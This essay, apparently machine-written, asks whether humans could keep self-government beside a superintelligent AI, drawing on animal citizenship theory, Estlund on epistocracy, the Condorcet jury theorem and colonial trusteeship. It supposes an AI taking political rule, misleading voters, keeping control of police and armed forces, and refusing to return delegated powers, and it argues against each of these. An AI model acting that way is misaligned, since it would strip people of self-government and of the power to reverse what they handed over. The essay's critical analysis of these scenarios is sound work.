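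Bauböck's *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* raises a doubt that is more worrying for humans. Bauböck accepts that cows and people might jointly decide how to share a sanctuary. But the sanctuary has to obey national laws, which cows cannot help write, because holding office and debating legislation take abilities that people can acquire and cows can't. Citizens are equals as makers of the law, so he concludes that animals can hardly become equal citizens of a democratic state. A superintelligent AI might reach the same conclusion about humans. If its laws dealt largely with matters that no human could learn to understand, humans might have an equal say in local decisions, such as where to dig a pond, but no say in the laws on land and water.

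Denizenship would probably be worse. Denizens live under the protection of a government they have no part in authorising, and Bauböck notes that liberal democracies have come to see this as a problem for humans unless it leads to citizenship. Donaldson and Kymlicka would let a city scare coyotes away from people. An AI that treated humans as denizens might likewise scare them away from its data centres, without asking them first where the data centres should go.

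Sovereignty seems to fit humans best, at least while they can still provide for themselves. *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (Donaldson and Kymlicka, 2013) describes sovereignty as a tool for protecting ways of life against conquest, colonisation and alien rule. It denies that communities must earn sovereignty by reaching some level of organisation, so on this view humans would not need to match the AI to qualify.

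The philosopher Oscar Horta objects that so many wild animals starve or kill one another that they live in something like failed states, which outsiders should help. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that murder rates are almost 100 times higher in some countries than in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer. Hondurans also have an interest in living their own way. In Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, people may still rescue an animal or stop a plague that would wipe out an ecosystem, but may not manage the wild to end hunger and predation.

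An AI that followed this rule would let some people die whom it could have saved. But humans, unlike deer, can ask for particular kinds of help and refuse the rest, so the AI could respect their sovereignty without leaving them alone.

Humans can also make agreements. *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a forum post mainly about what humans owe AIs, argues that relations between humans and AIs will be more like those between human groups of unequal power than those between humans and animals, because both sides can talk, trade and make commitments. Large countries, for example, often trade with small ones instead of invading them. A reader objected that slaveholders in North America could also talk to the people they enslaved. The post relies mainly on institutions and incentives to keep the peace. That is the right focus, but an AI that gained nothing from trading with humans would have little incentive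 to keep a treaty with them.

### The argument from competence

Someone might object to human sovereignty on the ground that the AI would simply govern better. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the general argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Applied to an AI, it runs:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. The AI knows these answers, and people mostly do not.
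3. Whoever knows the answers should rule.
4. So the AI should rule.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that political decisions can be better or worse and that some people are better judges of them. He rejects the third premise, that better judgment gives those people the right to rule, and calls it the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Estlund's short Cato Unbound post *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) adds that if being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else as long as their doctrine was true.

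In his view, expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to it. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race should rule the others. But a reasonable person might suspect that highly educated voters share some bias that nobody has noticed. It would be at least as reasonable to suspect an AI of such a bias, because its idea of what is good for people would come from a training process that nobody fully understood.

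Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to make good decisions, since a coin toss would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares it to a jury trial. Even if a jury convicts an innocent man, the jailer has a duty not to let him go, because trials are fairly good at finding the truth and people who disagree about much else can accept them. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, though not better than every alternative.

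The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people too. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees and says that some bosses are legitimate. Under majority rule, a voter who loses this year may win the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote Estlund's claim that epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, instead leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected" to others. They argue that this contrast may support direct democracy but does not extend so easily to representative democracy. Rule by an AI would be more permanent than either form of democracy. It would also be more permanent than rule by educated people, because someone without a degree can study for one but cannot become a superintelligent AI.

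Estlund's reply is least convincing against an AI with an excellent record. If an AI had governed a neighbouring country for fifty years, and independent observers found it fairer and safer than any democracy, doubting its expertise might no longer be reasonable. Estlund also allows that people can be under an authority they never accepted, if refusing it would have been wrong. For example, he thinks that a man who owes a friend a favour may have a duty to follow the friend's directions in cleaning out a garage, even if he refuses. The AI's supporters could say that people would be wrong to refuse a ruler who would save millions of lives.

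But people could use the AI's knowledge without accepting it as their ruler. An expert witness may know far more about DNA than any juror, but she has no vote on the verdict. The jurors will sometimes ignore her and get it wrong. Keeping decisions in human hands has the same serious drawback, since some people might die if voters ignored an AI's advice on medicine or safety. Voters could reduce that risk by listening carefully, without giving up the power to refuse.

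*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports Jason Brennan's argument that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, because epistocracy is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. The argument has some force, since a vote gives a person a little power over others. But if "uninformed" meant less informed than a superintelligent AI, every human would lose the vote.

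### Relative and absolute ability

The AI might exceed humans in ability by more than humans exceed chimpanzees, and people don't think chimpanzees should vote on public decisions such as where to build a hospital. How much this gap matters depends on whether self-government requires relative ability, meaning that nobody else could govern the people much better, or absolute ability, meaning that the people can govern itself well enough.

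A relative standard has odd results. Suppose a town has governed itself sensibly for a century, and then engineers nearby switch on a superintelligent AI. The residents still know everything they knew before and can discuss it just as well, but under a relative standard they would lose their right to govern themselves as soon as the AI was switched on.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 makes a similar point about group decisions. Suppose n voters choose between two options, and each independently has a probability p of picking the better one. The probability that a majority picks it is

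P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who choose correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to select k voters from n. If p is 0.51, a majority of 1,000 voters will be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98% of the time. Estlund says that 1,000 such voters are almost certain to be right, which is too optimistic. The formula does not include the AI's ability, so the presence of a better judge does not make a majority less reliable.

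Estlund doubts that the theorem can justify democracy, partly because many political choices have more than two options and partly because prejudice can make voters worse than chance. If each voter had a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,000 would be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same AI's summary of the issues, the majority might be little more reliable than a single voter.

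An AI could therefore make human decisions worse by misleading voters or by making the questions harder. Residents who can decide sensibly about a river may be unable to judge a new kind of reactor that no human engineer understands. If the AI insisted on building such technology and then said that people could not cope with the decisions, it would be like the sanctuary that never let its orphaned fox learn to hunt. The AI should explain the reactor or not build it, and if it did neither, that would not entitle it to rule.

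The absolute standard also explains why chimpanzees don't vote. They cannot discuss a hospital, and they would be no better at it if humans had never existed, so their exclusion does not depend on humans being cleverer. A wide gap between humans and an AI would therefore not put humans in the chimpanzees' position. Humans have debated, adopted and repealed laws for thousands of years, though often badly, which counts against any claim by the AI that true self-government takes a further ability humans cannot conceive of.

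### Who judges readiness?

People have used the argument from competence against one another. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended individual freedom but excluded societies he considered backward. He thought despotism was legitimate there if it aimed to improve the people it ruled. He had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. In another book, in a passage Estlund quotes, Mill wrote that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but admitted that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

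After the First World War, the League of Nations' founding treaty made a similar exception for territories that the defeated powers had lost. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, as reproduced by the United Nations, calls the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and places them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". A tutor's powers depended on how developed its wards were thought to be. Some communities of the former Turkish Empire were to have independence once they could "stand alone", and their wishes were to count in the choice of tutor. The article does not mention the wishes of Central Africans, and it let the tutor of South West Africa govern the territory as part of its own.

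Each tutor had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But the tutors were reporting on their own conduct. The article also sets no deadline for independence and does not say how, or to whom, a people could prove itself ready. South West Africa, under South African rule, did not become independent until 1990, as Namibia.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) said that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It does not deny that a people might be unprepared. A pretext is a false reason, so the wording might still allow a ruler with sincere doubts to delay. But that exception would make the rule easy to evade, because an insincere ruler would claim to have the same doubts.

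A keeper that judges whether its wards are ready to govern themselves can choose the test, mark it, and stay in power if they fail. It can also prevent them from improving, because people learn to govern largely by governing. An AI in this position would have the same conflict of interest. If it promised to let a town's residents make the rules once they had shown they could, but never let them practise, they might never qualify.

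The colonial precedent fails in one important respect. Colonial powers falsely claimed that the peoples they ruled were unfit for self-government, but an AI's claim to be a more capable ruler might be true, and a fair test might confirm it. If it were true, anyone who objects to colonial rule only because its claims were false would have no objection to rule by the AI.

The UN General Assembly gave a different reason, which does not depend on who is more capable. It declared that all peoples have a right to determine their own political status, and did not require them to pass a test first. Greater ability also does not prove good intentions. The colonial powers often had better ships and guns than the peoples they conquered, and this made them more dangerous.

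### Powers that people can take back

A people can govern itself without making every decision itself. In resolution 1541, from the same session as the declaration, the UN General Assembly recognised three ways for a territory to reach full self-government: independence, integration with an independent state, or free association with one. Free association must be the people's informed and democratic choice. The territory writes its own constitution without interference and can change its status later. The United Nations' *Trusteeship and decolonization* records that Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in October 1994 under a compact of free association with the United States, which is responsible for its defence.

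People could in principle make a similar arrangement with an AI, handing over some decisions while keeping the power to reverse this. To use that power, they would have to notice when things were going badly, have someone else who could do the work, and be able to take the decisions back even if the AI objected.

| Decision handed to the AI | Would people notice if it went badly? | Could they take it back? |
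|---|---|---|
| Bus timetables | Yes, when they missed their connections | Yes, within days |
| Water treatment | Yes, if they did their own tests | Only while enough people could run the plant |
| Children's temperaments, through the choice of embryos | Perhaps not for decades | Not for children already born |
| Police and armed forces | Probably | Only if the AI agreed to give them up |

Suppose the town has 20 people who can run the water treatment plant and needs at least eight. The AI takes over, and each year the town loses a tenth of the people who can still run the plant. About 12 remain after five years, and fewer than eight after nine. If the contract let voters reconsider only every ten years, their first chance would come too late. The town could hold the vote every five years instead, or have a human crew run the plant for one month a year and train replacements.

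Small delegations can also add up. If the town handed over 50 services that each needed 20 trained people, it could probably take back any one of them. But taking them all back at once would require 1,000 trained people, a tenth of the population. The residents would therefore have to consider everything they had already handed over before adding another service, even one as harmless as the bus timetable.

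The residents should keep the right to decide when to end the arrangement. If the AI could refuse to return a power until it judged them ready, they would be in much the same position as the peoples under Article 22. The residents' children, who never agreed to the arrangement, would also need a chance to vote on it, and enough practice in governing to manage without the AI if they voted to end it.
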